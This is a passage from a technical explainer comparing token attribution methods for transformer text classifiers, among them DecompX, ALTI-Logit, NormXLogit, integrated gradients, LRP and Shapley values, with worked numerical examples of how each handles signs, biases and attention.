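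Modarressi and colleagues note in the DecompX paper that changing the classification head cannot affect scores computed as the lengths of the encoder's contribution vectors. They conclude that such scores are not a suitable representation of the model's decision-making, and they later test DecompX without the head.

The argument also applies, with little adjustment, to BERT's head, which has a pooling layer and biases. Negating the weights and bias of the final linear layer flips the sign of every logit on every input. Any attribution method that gives opposite results for opposite functions must then flip the sign of its attributions, but scores computed from the encoder alone do not change.

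Per-class attributions require both the full contribution vectors and the head's weights. With only length scores and the head's weights, A and B would still tie. The contribution vectors alone are also insufficient, because they are the same for all three classifiers in the table.

### What a length can rule out

A length does limit how large a per-class attribution can be. For a linear head, the cosine formula from the toy classifier gives

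$$\lvert y_{c \leftarrow k} \rvert \le \lVert v_k \rVert\, \lVert w_c \rVert$$

If a token's contribution vector has a length of 0.01 and the weight vector of class $c$ has a length of 3, the token changes the logit of class $c$ by at most 0.03 in either direction, so it cannot be a major reason for a logit of 2.

A long vector, like token A's, does not mean that the token contributes much to any class's score. A short vector can rule out a large contribution, but only if we know the length of each class's weights, which comes from the head. In a long text, small shares can also add up. A hundred tokens with shares of 0.03 each would contribute 3 points in total.

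The bound also applies only to the length of the actual contribution vector. In BERT, this is the vector after the pooling layer, since that is what the final linear map receives. The other scores have no such bound. In the table, A has an ALTI-style score of 0, but with the original head it adds 2 to class 1 and subtracts 2 from class 3. A low attention weight doesn't guarantee a small effect either, because the vector it multiplies may be long.

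### Joint training, predicted labels and probes

Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder and the output head together, so the encoder's behaviour reflects the head to some extent. It also tends to make the encoder move task-relevant information to the CLS position, so a high score is some evidence that a token matters for the task.

An importance score computed without the output head cannot show which class a token supports. For example, we could fine-tune BERT on SST-2 twice, with the same initial encoder, example order and random choices, but in the second run swap the labels "positive" and "negative" along with the two classes' initial weights in the head. The loss and its gradient for the encoder would be the same at every step, so the runs would end with identical encoders and the same head weights, swapped between the classes. Every importance score computed without the head would be the same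 in both models, but if "superb" raised the first output in one model, it would raise the second output in the other.

In practice, readers tend to supply the sign themselves, based on what the words mean. GlobEnc highlights "waste" in "big fat waste of time", and ALTI highlights "depressing" in a negative restaurant review. English speakers can see which way these words ought to push the prediction. But this guess fails when a classifier has learned to respond to a word in an unexpected way, which is one of the main things an explanation should reveal.

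Attaching the predicted label to the scores adds information about the whole text but none about individual tokens. If the model predicts "positive", the highlighted tokens are not necessarily reasons for "positive". With the negated head in the table, the predicted class is 3. Attaching that label to the lengths would present A and B as equally good reasons for class 3, although A contributes +2 and B contributes nothing. The ALTI-style scores would be more misleading, because they assign all the importance to B.

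Another approach is to include the class in the input text. *AtMan* (2023), a paper on explaining generative transformers, adapts rollout by appending the target answer to the prompt and summing only the attention from the answer's positions. The scores can then change with the target, but this is because the input changes too. They are still non-negative, and negating the output layer alone would not change them. *AtMan* notes that rollout ignores the model's output distribution.

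One can get signed, per-class numbers without the original output head by training a new linear classifier (a probe) on the encoder's summary vectors for many labelled texts. The numbers are the dot products of each contribution vector with the probe's weights for a class. This requires the full contribution vectors, so it can't be used with a method that has kept only one number per token. The probe is itself an output head, so the numbers measure contributions to the probe's scores, which may have different causes from the original classifier's scores.

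A probe's token attributions can differ from the original classifier's even when their scores agree on every available text. Suppose the second entry of the toy summary vector is twice the first in all these texts, as in (1, 2). The original head gives class 2 the weights (0, 1), but a probe with the weights (2, 0) would compute the same class 2 scores. In the toy example, B accounts for the original classifier's whole score of 2, whereas in the probe A contributes +4, C contributes −2 and B contributes nothing. Real summary vectors are unlikely to be so regular, but strong correlations between their entries also allow a probe with different weights to produce nearly the same scores.

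## Splitting each class score among the input tokens

DecompX, the method of Modarressi and colleagues, keeps the whole contribution vectors and the weights of the output head. It repeats BERT's computation from the embeddings to the logits, but at every step it keeps a separate vector for each input token, whereas BERT keeps only the sum of these vectors.

### From the embeddings to the final CLS vector

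DecompX writes the vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ as a sum of contribution vectors, one for each of the $N$ input tokens:

$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

Before the first layer, DecompX attributes the embedding at position $i$ entirely to token $i$ and sets the other contribution vectors at that position to zero. The embedding also encodes the position, so a token's share includes the effect of its position. For the six tokens of "Slow but superb.", DecompX carries 36 vectors through each layer, while BERT carries six.

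The attention step takes a weighted sum over positions. If the attention weights are treated as known numbers, the step is linear, and each token's part goes through it separately:

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{i,j}^{h}\, x_{j \leftarrow k}\, W_{\text{Att}}^{h}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}^{h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when it updates position $i$, and $W_{\text{Att}}^{h}$ combines the head's value matrix with its output projection. The formula adds up all of token $k$'s contributions to position $i$, whichever positions they pass through, so opposite vectors from the same token cancel as they do in BERT.

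The residual connection adds $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ to $z_{i \leftarrow k}$. For layer normalization, DecompX uses the formula of Kobayashi and colleagues, which divides each token's part by the standard deviation of the whole vector.

### The activation function

The feed-forward network is harder, because a non-linear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values. GlobEnc left the network out for this reason. DecompX replaces the activation function $f$, separately for each unit of the network, with a straight line through the origin that meets the curve at the point where the unit actually is:

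$$\theta = \frac{f(\zeta)}{\zeta}, \qquad f(\zeta) = \theta\,\zeta = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \theta\,\zeta_{k}$$

The unit's input is $\zeta$, and $\zeta_k$ is the part that comes from token $k$. All tokens get the same slope $\theta$, so their shares add up to the unit's output.

For example, suppose "slow" contributes −1 to a unit's input and "superb" contributes +2, for a total of 1. BERT's activation function, GeLU, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below that input. At 1 the probability is 0.84, so the output is 0.84 and the ratio of output to input is also 0.84. Multiplying each contribution by this ratio gives −0.84 for "slow" and +1.68 for "superb", which add up to 0.84. Applying GeLU to each contribution separately would give −0.16 and +1.95, and their sum is more than twice the true output.

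Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through the origin and never decreases. GeLU does decrease for some negative inputs, but they ignore this because its values there are small. The decrease doesn't change the sign of any token's part as it passes through the unit, because the slope GeLU(x)/x is a probability and therefore positive.

### The output head

After twelve layers, DecompX has one contribution vector per token for the final CLS vector. It treats the output head as another feed-forward network. It applies the pooling layer's linear map to each token's vector, scales the result by slopes computed for the tanh function, and uses the last linear map to get each token's contribution to each class score.

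If "slow" contributes −0.5 to the input of one pooling layer entry and "superb" contributes +1.5, the total is 1.0. Since tanh(1.0) is 0.762, the slope is 0.762 / 1.0 = 0.762, and the shares are −0.38 and +1.14. If the "positive" class has a weight of 2 on this entry, "slow" adds −0.76 to the positive logit and "superb" adds +2.28. If the "negative" class has a weight of −2, they add +0.76 and −2.28 to the negative logit. Summing over all 768 entries gives the table of tokens by classes, in which each column adds up to its class's logit.

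The same method works for other kinds of head. For example, a model that answers questions by marking a passage in a text has one head for the start and one for the end, and Modarressi and colleagues describe how to continue the decomposition through both.

### Where the biases go

The steps above account for everything that comes from a token's vector, but BERT also adds constant bias vectors that no input token produces. Each layer has five: one in the attention step, two in the layer normalizations, and two in the linear maps of the feed-forward network. Twelve layers have 60, and the output head adds two more. If DecompX dropped them, the shares would no longer add up to the logits.

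Modarressi and colleagues therefore divide each bias among the tokens by a rule they call AbsDot. Token $k$ receives the fraction

$$\omega_k = \frac{\lvert b \cdot z_k \rvert}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \lvert b \cdot z_m \rvert}$$

of the bias $b$, where $z_k$ is the token's part of the vector before the bias is added. A token gets a large fraction if its part is long and lies along the line of the bias, in either direction. The reasoning is that a bias affects such vectors most. They rejected cosine similarity alone because it would also hand bias to padding tokens, whose vectors have almost no length. They report that preliminary tests supported AbsDot, but they acknowledge that other rules are possible.

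*decompx utils*, a settings file from the method's code on Hugging Face, lists several ways to handle a bias. Users can divide it among the tokens equally, according to the lengths of the tokens' parts, or by cosine similarity. They can also give all of it to CLS or keep it in a separate row that belongs to no token.

The choice can change signs. Suppose the parts of one logit before the last bias are −0.6 for "slow", +0.2 for "but", +3.2 for "superb" and 0 for CLS, and the bias is −1.2. (With only one output, AbsDot divides the bias in proportion to the absolute size of the parts.)

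| Rule | CLS | slow | but | superb | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias left out | 0 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +3.20 | 2.80 |
| AbsDot | 0 | −0.78 | +0.14 | +2.24 | 1.60 |
| Equal shares | −0.30 | −0.90 | −0.10 | +2.90 | 1.60 |
| All to CLS | −1.20 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +3.20 | 1.60 |

The last three rows each add up to the correct logit of 1.60. "But" counts in favour of the class under two of these rules and against it under the third. AbsDot also assigns most of the negative bias to "superb", the token that supports the class most strongly, only because its part is the largest.

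Modarressi and colleagues write that adding the bias "fixes the origin", meaning that it shows which tokens have a positive effect and which a negative one. In their MNLI example, leaving out the biases preserved the order of the tokens but not their signs, and gave the separator token a disproportionate weight. This is a good reason to include the biases in some way, but it doesn't show that AbsDot puts zero in the right place, since every rule that distributes the whole bias gives the correct total. Their masking experiments couldn't show this either, because they use only the order of the tokens.

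A large score will usually keep its sign under any reasonable rule, but the sign of a score near zero may come from the rule rather than the token. Rerunning the decomposition with the other settings shows which signs depend on the rule.

### In what sense the split is exact

According to Modarressi and colleagues, DecompX gives the "exact positive/negative effect" of each token on each class. These effects add up exactly to the class score, apart from rounding error. Other ways of splitting the score have the same sum, so the individual effects are not exact in the same sense.

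For the unit that received −1 from "slow" and +2 from "superb", one alternative is to start from an input of zero, add the two contributions one after the other, and record how much each changes the output. These changes depend on the order, so one averages them over both orders. Another alternative is to remove one contribution at a time from the full input and record how much the output falls or rises.

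| Way of splitting the unit's output | slow | superb | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared slope (DecompX) | −0.84 | +1.68 | 0.84 |
| Average over both orders | −0.64 | +1.48 | 0.84 |
| Removing one contribution at a time | −1.11 | +1.00 | −0.11 |

The first two rows are both complete, yet they give different sizes for each word's effect. The third isn't complete, but it measures effect as many readers understand it, by what would have happened without the token. On this basis, "slow" matters slightly more than "superb", while the shared slope gives it half the effect of "superb".

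The gap widens when one token switches a unit off. If "slow" contributes −4 and "superb" +2, the total is −2 and GeLU returns about −0.05. The slope is only 0.02, so the shares are −0.09 for "slow" and +0.05 for "superb". Without "slow", the unit would have returned 1.95, so the word lowered the output by 2.00 but receives a score of −0.09.

Modarressi and colleagues considered giving each token its own slope, which might follow the curve more closely. They kept a single slope because it guarantees completeness with little overhead, and because more complex schemes would need more justification.

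### Influences that receive no score

DecompX takes the slope, the attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalization from the finished run and uses them as multipliers. Every token helps determine all three, but DecompX doesn't credit any token for that influence.

Attention is probably the most important case, because it determines how much the model draws from each word. In "Slow but superb.", "but" mainly signals that what follows should get more weight. Suppose that, per unit of attention, the value vector of "slow" contributes −2 to the positive class score and that of "superb" contributes +2. Suppose also that without "but", the CLS position would give each a weight of 0.5, so their contributions would cancel. Now suppose that "but" changes the keys at both positions, so that CLS gives 0.2 to "slow", 0.7 to "superb" and 0.1 to "but", whose own value vector contributes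 nothing to this class. The score is now −0.4 + 1.4 = 1.0. DecompX assigns −0.4 to "slow", +1.4 to "superb" and 0 to "but", although adding "but" raised the score from 0 to 1.0.

Negation and intensifiers could also work this way. A trained model may instead pass the information through value vectors, in which case DecompX would capture it. A zero in the table therefore means that the token either had no effect on the score or affected it only by changing the multipliers.

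If a token's part doubles the standard deviation at some position, it halves every other token's part there, and that reduction is counted in the other tokens' scores.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes these constants as a drawback that an additive split requires. Gradient methods don't need them, since a gradient accounts for how the attention weights would change with the input. But a plain gradient measures sensitivity, so it doesn't divide the logit among the tokens.

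DecompX in effect builds a stand-in for the classifier. It freezes the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes at the values they had for one text, which makes the network a linear function of the embeddings plus constants. On that text, the stand-in gives the same logits as BERT. Setting a token's embedding to zero in the stand-in, while leaving the constants alone, changes each logit by exactly the token's share before any bias is added, so "exact" is justified for the stand-in. BERT itself would recompute the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes, and only experiments can show how closely its response resembles the stand-in's.

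### ALTI-Logit: splitting the logit of a word

Modarressi and colleagues built DecompX for BERT-like encoders and write that limited resources kept them from evaluating it on language models such as GPT-2. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents ALTI-Logit, which splits the logits of decoder-only models among the input tokens to explain why a model favours a particular next word. It therefore also suits classification by prompt, where the class scores are the logits of label words or characters.

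The models they study normalize the input of each step and leave its output alone. Each attention step and feed-forward network simply adds its result to a running total at the last position $t$, and the final vector is the sum of these additions. Taking the dot product with the output weights $U_w$ of word $w$ splits the logit in the same way (leaving out biases):

$$\text{logit}_w = \underbrace{\sum_{l} o_t^{l}\, U_w}_{\text{feed-forward}} + \underbrace{\sum_{l}\sum_{j} T_{t,j}^{l}(x_j^{l-1})\, U_w}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{x_t^{0}\, U_w}_{\text{embedding}}$$

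In this formula, $o_t^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward network in layer $l$, and $T_{t,j}^{l}(x_j^{l-1})$ is the attention step's contribution from position $j$. As in DecompX, the attention weights and the standard deviations are treated as constants.

Each attention term belongs to a position, and by the middle layers each position holds a mixture of tokens. Ferrando and colleagues therefore divide each term among the input tokens. They use the mixing weights from ALTI, their earlier method, and combine them across layers with rollout, which multiplies them. In their example, the model predicts "time", and two positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

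This takes less computation than carrying whole vectors through the network, but it loses some sign information. Mixing weights are never negative, so all the tokens mixed into a position get the sign of that position's term. If the position of "superb" adds 4 to the logit of the label "positive", and its vector is three quarters "superb" and one quarter "slow", then "slow" gets +1, even if its part of the vector lowered the logit. A token can have a negative total only if it is mixed into positions whose terms are negative.

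The token scores also don't add up to the logit, because they leave out the feed-forward terms and the embedding term. Ferrando and colleagues found individual units in the feed-forward networks that favour grammatically correct words. One unit in GPT-2 Small raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that". After "William described this", for example, it favours "movie" over "movies". The information must come from "this", but ALTI-Logit doesn't include the unit's contribution in that word's score.

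Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on grammatical choices, on identifying who is given something, and on translation. They didn't test it on classification prompts, which contain instructions and a list of options as well as the text to classify. All of these tokens would receive scores. The researchers recommend using the method alongside other debugging tools, and caution against treating its output as a definitive explanation.

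*DePass* (2025) is closer to DecompX. It carries whole vectors through each layer of a language model with the attention scores fixed, and divides the output of every feed-forward unit among the components it tracks. The components sum to the model's original internal vector, so none of the feed-forward output is left unassigned.

### LogAt and NormXLogit: applying the head to every token

Abbasi and colleagues avoid decomposition altogether. LogAt, the simpler of their two methods, applies the head to the final vector at every position, not just the one at CLS, and reads off the logits. NormXLogit then multiplies each logit by the length of the token's input embedding:

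$$\text{LogAt}_{c,k} = \text{head}(x_k^{L})_c, \qquad \text{NormXLogit}_{c,k} = \lVert x_k^{0} \rVert \; \text{head}(x_k^{L})_c$$

Here $x_k^{L}$ is the final vector at position $k$ and $x_k^{0}$ is the embedding. The multiplication can't change a score's sign, but it moves the scores of tokens with long embeddings away from zero.

Abbasi and colleagues give two reasons why this should work. First, CLS starts out the same for every text and builds its final vector from the tokens that matter for the task, so it should resemble those tokens. Second, attention mixes positions less than one might expect, so the final vector at each position should still mostly represent the token at that position.

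Both are reasons to expect a correlation, but they don't make the scores contributions. The head never receives the final vectors at the other positions, so erasing them all after the last layer would leave every logit unchanged. LogAt would give a token a high score if the head would classify its final vector as strongly positive, even if the token had no effect on CLS.

Fine-tuning trains the head only on CLS vectors, so it does not directly control the head's output for vectors from other positions. Each LogAt score also includes the full bias of its class, so summing the scores over a 20-token text counts the bias 20 times. The six NormXLogit scores for "A great movie with poor performers" add up to +13, but the method does not relate this sum to the model's logit.

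LogAt has a further problem in decoder-only classifiers, where the head normally reads the last token. For that token, LogAt returns the model's own logit, so if the text ends with a full stop, the full stop gets the entire class score regardless of what it contributed. Earlier tokens are scored from vectors that contain no information about the words that follow.

A result from Abbasi and colleagues suggests that LogAt detects what a vector represents, which may differ from what the model used. They had RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fill in a hidden word in grammatical test sentences, and used LogAt to score the visible words for various possible outputs. Scores for the output "plural" identified the word that decides the grammatical form better than scores for the correct answer did. The vector at that word evidently resembled the word "plural", even though the model did not have to predict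 "plural".

For tasks with a single numerical output, such as rating the similarity of two sentences, LogAt takes the absolute difference between the head's output for the token and its output for CLS. This score has no sign, and it appears to be inverted if a high score is supposed to mean an important token, because a token whose vector gives exactly the model's prediction scores zero.

Despite these objections, Abbasi and colleagues found that NormXLogit did better than gradient methods in many of their masking tests. It also works on any transformer with a head, including LLAMA 2, which they think DecompX may not work on.

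### Running costs

Abbasi and colleagues timed the methods on BERT, using a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The first four rows of the table give the seconds per text when the card processes one text at a time. The last two rows, from their preprint, give the largest number of 512-token texts that fit in memory at once and the seconds per text at that batch size.

| | Gradient length | Integrated gradients | DecompX | NormXLogit |
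|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 120 tokens | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 360 tokens | 0.76 | 1.47 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 512 tokens | 0.78 | 1.79 | 2.36 | 0.36 |
| Largest batch (512 tokens) | 100 | 2 | 1 | 750 |
| Seconds per text in that batch | 0.0076 | 1.41 | 2.36 | 0.0005 |

For inputs of up to 120 tokens, DecompX takes barely longer than NormXLogit and about half as long as computing a gradient. At 512 tokens, DecompX is the slowest of the four methods, and with full batches NormXLogit is more than 4,000 times faster.

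Storing the contribution vectors takes a lot of memory because their number grows with the square of the text's length. A 512-token text has 262,144 of them in each layer. With 768 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, one layer's set takes up about 0.8 GB. Inside the feed-forward network, which is four times as wide, the set takes up 3.2 GB. BERT's own vectors for the same text need about 1.6 MB.

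A single run of either DecompX or NormXLogit gives the attributions for all classes, because the computation differs between classes only in the last linear map. Both methods are fast enough to explain individual texts as short as film-review sentences or HateXplain posts, so speed is a weak reason to give up completeness there. For long documents or large collections, DecompX quickly becomes impractical.

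## Gradient, relevance and removal methods applied to a chosen class

DecompX carries each token's contribution forward to the class scores. Other methods start from one class score, $y_c$. Some trace it back to the tokens, and others change the text and measure how $y_c$ changes. They all use the output head, so replacing the head can change their results, as it should. But several of them lose the sign of the attribution at a later step.

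### Gradient times input

Backpropagation computes the gradient of $y_c$ with respect to every token's embedding in one backward pass. Each token's gradient has as many entries as its embedding, but a heatmap shows only one number per token.

Gradient times input takes the dot product of the embedding $x_k$ and its gradient:

$$r_{c,k} = x_k \cdot \nabla_{x_k} y_c$$

The result is positive if, to a first approximation, lengthening the embedding would raise the class score, and negative if it would lower it. The common alternative is the gradient's length. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tried both the L1 length (the sum of absolute values) and the squared Euclidean length, and reported whichever did better.

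The choice matters a great deal. Suppose embeddings have two entries, and the gradients are those of the positive class score:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Dot product | L1 length | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (1, −1) | (−1, 2) | −3 | 3 | 2.24 |
| superb | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | +3 | 3 | 2.24 |

The two words have opposite effects, but their gradients have the same length. If the negative class's logit were the exact opposite of the positive class's, its gradients would be (1, −2) and (−2, −1). The dot products would change sign but the gradient lengths would not, so heatmaps based on length would be identical for the two classes. Summing the absolute values of the entry-by-entry products, as Abbasi and colleagues do for the gradient methods in their comparison, also gives 3 for both words.

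The length of a gradient measures only sensitivity. If each entry of an embedding can change by at most 0.01, an L1 length of 3 means the class score can rise or fall by up to about 0.03.

Averaging scores over many texts can also remove their sign. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, computes signed relevance scores for each sample and then averages their absolute values. An input that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half would appear important, but the average would not show that its effects went in opposite directions.

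Even a signed gradient describes only the effect of small changes in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the input alone produced the output of 1. The tanh function in BERT's pooling layer flattens similarly. At an input of 3, its output is 0.995 and its slope is only about 0.01.

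### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by collecting gradients along the way from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For entry $i$ of the input, the attribution is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

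In practice one replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps usually enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a class and a baseline, for instance zero vectors in place of the word embeddings.
2. Mix the baseline and the real embeddings in steps, run the classifier on each mixture and compute the gradient of $y_c$.
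3. Average the gradients and multiply each entry by the difference between the real embedding and the baseline.
4. Add up the entries of each token, keeping their signs.
5. Check that the token scores add up to the class score minus the baseline's class score, and use more steps if they don't.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.

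The scores can expose odd reasons for a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for. They found sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number, but also found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

Every score is relative to the baseline. If a class score is twice some input feature and the feature has a value of 1, the attribution is +2 from a baseline of 0 and −1 from a baseline of 1.5. In the same way, a mildly positive word might support "positive" when compared with no word and oppose it when compared with "superb". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* leaves integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because the results depend on the baseline, which users can't tune without a known correct explanation. Another weakness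 is that the intermediate mixtures aren't the embeddings of any text and are unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score itself and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. In a linear layer, an input $z_i$ receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to each output $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

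The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. At an activation function with one input and one output, all relevance passes through unchanged. A contribution with the opposite sign from the total $z_j$ reverses the sign of the relevance it receives, which is how negative scores arise.

In the pooling-layer example from the previous section, one entry adds 1.52 to the positive logit. LRP passes the 1.52 back through tanh unchanged and splits it in proportion to the inputs from "slow" (−0.5) and "superb" (+1.5). This gives −0.76 to "slow" and +2.28 to "superb", the same shares that DecompX computes working forwards.

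A version of LRP that Ali and colleagues published in 2022 treats attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalization as constants, as DecompX does. With proportional splitting everywhere else, both methods describe the same linear approximation of the classifier. They differ in the direction of the calculation and in how they handle biases. In LRP, a bias absorbs part of the relevance, so the token scores add up exactly to the logit only in a network without biases. Like DecompX, this version of LRP misses tokens that act only by redirecting attention.

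Early versions stopped short of the tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads and did not continue to the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, go the whole way and no longer hold the attention weights constant. When a weight multiplies a value vector, their rule gives half the relevance to each factor. The weight's half goes on through the softmax:

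$$R_i = a_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Here $R'_i$ is the relevance of attention weight $s_i$, and $a_i$ is that weight's raw score before the softmax. The relevance then passes to the queries and keys.

AttnLRP can assign relevance to "but". In the earlier example, "but" raised the positive score from 0 to 1.0 by shifting attention towards "superb", yet DecompX gave it zero. AttnLRP splits the +1.4 that arrives through "superb" equally between the value vector and the attention weight, giving each +0.7. If the raw attention scores for "slow", "superb" and "but" are 0.69, 1.95 and 0, the softmax rule passes −0.21, +0.68 and 0 back to them. Part of the +0.68 then reaches "but" if "but" helped to form the key at the position of "superb".

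The equal split is a convention, however, and its result depends on how the network's designer grouped the multiplications. For a product of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, the rule gives half the relevance to $c$ and a quarter each to $a$ and $b$ if the network computes $(ab)c$, but half to $a$ if it computes $a(bc)$, even though the output is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises this objection to AttnLRP's rule for products. Sundararajan and colleagues made the general point against LRP in 2017, using two small networks that give the same output for every input but receive different attributions. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same attributions, because gradients depend only on the function a network computes.

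### Class gradients combined with attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combine relevance with rollout. They start the propagation with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, and carry it back to the attention weights in every layer. One difficulty is that relevance can explode at a residual connection. Two inputs of 148.4 and −147.4 add up to 1, and a proportional rule gives them relevances of just that size. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance at residual connections and in matrix products. They then build a matrix for each layer $b$:

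$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}$$

$\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to the attention weights, and $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance of those weights. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. The plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying the matrices and reading the CLS row gives the token scores.

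The map refers to a class but contains no negative numbers, so a low score may belong to an irrelevant token or to one that strongly opposes the class. High scores are also ambiguous, because a gradient of −2 and a relevance of −0.5 have the same product, +1, as a gradient of +2 and a relevance of +0.5. Achtibat and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of the mean squared relevance, and squaring removes the sign, as clipping does. The formula therefore does not fully justify reading the map as "evidence for the class". Achtibat and colleagues also object to a later simplification that uses only positive products of attention and gradient, because it ignores counteracting evidence.

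*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) adapts Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition. The adapted method multiplies a layer's output vectors by the gradient of the chosen class score, adds up the entries, and only then sets negative totals to zero. Since a vector in a late layer mixes information from several tokens, the method uses the head that BERT-like models use to predict hidden words to estimate which input tokens each vector represents, and distributes the scores accordingly. A word in "Slow but superb." that counts against "positive" does not show up in the positive map, but it may show up in a second map for the negative class.

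Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, a paper from 2022, start from the same product but leave the negative values in. With the entries of each vector added up, their score for token $k$ is

$$\text{AttCAT}_{c,k} = \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\alpha_k^{l}\,\big(h_k^{l} \cdot \nabla_{h_k^{l}}\, y_c\big)\Big]$$

where $h_k^{l}$ is the output of layer $l$ at the token's position and $\alpha_k^{l}$ stands for its attention weights. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign comes entirely from the dot product. In "I do not like this movie", the scores for the negative class are +0.72 for "not" and −0.37 for "like". This is what one would hope for, though "this" also gets −0.27, which is harder to explain.

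AttCAT's signed scores do not divide the logit among the tokens, because the method adds attention-weighted scores from twelve layers, each of which already reflects an effect on the same class score. A position in a middle layer also mixes information from several tokens, so part of the score at "like" may be due to "not". In the last layer of a CLS classifier, every gradient except the one at CLS must be zero, because the head uses only the CLS vector. The heatmap that Qiang and colleagues print for the example is consistent with this, since all its last-layer scores round to zero. The first two layers contribute 0.33 of the 0.72 for "not".

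### Removing one token

The most direct method, often called occlusion or leave-one-out, needs no access to the network's interior. It runs the classifier with and without the token and takes the difference:

$$r_{c,k} = y_c(x) - y_c(x_{\setminus k})$$

A positive score means the class score fell when the token was removed. The classifier recomputes everything, including attention, so in the example above "but" gets the full +1.0 it added to the score.

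Removing one word at a time can miss the effect of redundant words. Suppose a review calls a film "great and amusing", and the positive logit is 3 if at least one of the two adjectives is present and 0 if neither is. Removing either adjective alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although together they account for all 3 points. The method can also overcount words that only have an effect together. If "not bad" adds 2 points only when both words are present, each word scores 2, and the scores add up to twice the phrase's effect.

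Removal also creates unusual texts. A reviewer would not write "Slow but .", and the classifier may respond to the broken sentence as well as to the missing word. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to deleting pixels from images. A mask symbol or a zero vector can fill the gap, but each measures something slightly different, so the scores may differ. Rare words can be split into several tokens, and removing "less" from "flightless" leaves a different word. The library that Poché and colleagues describe therefore scores whole words by default.

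### LIME and Shapley values

LIME and Shapley values both use many combinations of missing tokens. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the classifier on many versions of a text with random tokens removed. It then fits a linear function that predicts $y_c$ from which tokens are present, giving more weight to versions close to the original. A token's score is its signed coefficient in this function. In Poché and colleagues' emotion example, LIME attributes the prediction of joy mainly to "thrilled".

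The four versions of "great and amusing" have logits of 3, 3, 3 and 0. If they are weighted equally, each adjective gets a coefficient of 1.5. As the version without either adjective loses weight, the coefficients shrink towards zero, which is the score each adjective gets when tokens are removed one at a time. LIME's scores therefore depend on the width of the neighbourhood it uses. They also don't generally add up to the class score. With equal weights, the coefficients and the constant term sum to 3.75, but the true logit is 3.

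Shapley values come from the theory of dividing the proceeds of cooperation. The average over both orders in the previous section was a Shapley value for two inputs. With more tokens, one averages each token's effect over all possible orders of adding them to a baseline in which every token is missing:

$$\phi_{c,k} = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[y_c(S \cup \{k\}) - y_c(S)\big]$$

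Here $S$ runs over all sets of tokens that don't include $k$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The changes in any one order add up to the full difference from the baseline, so their averages do too. "Great" and "amusing" get 1.5 each, and "not" and "bad" get 1 each.

Even two complete methods with the same baseline can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, whereas the Shapley value assigns half to each input. They admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

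The disagreement can extend to the sign. In the previous section, "slow" contributed −4 and "superb" +2 to a GeLU unit, which then returned about −0.05. If we treat this output as the class score and the two contributions as the inputs, with zero as the baseline, the methods give:

| Method | slow | superb | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.34 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Integrated gradients, LRP | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
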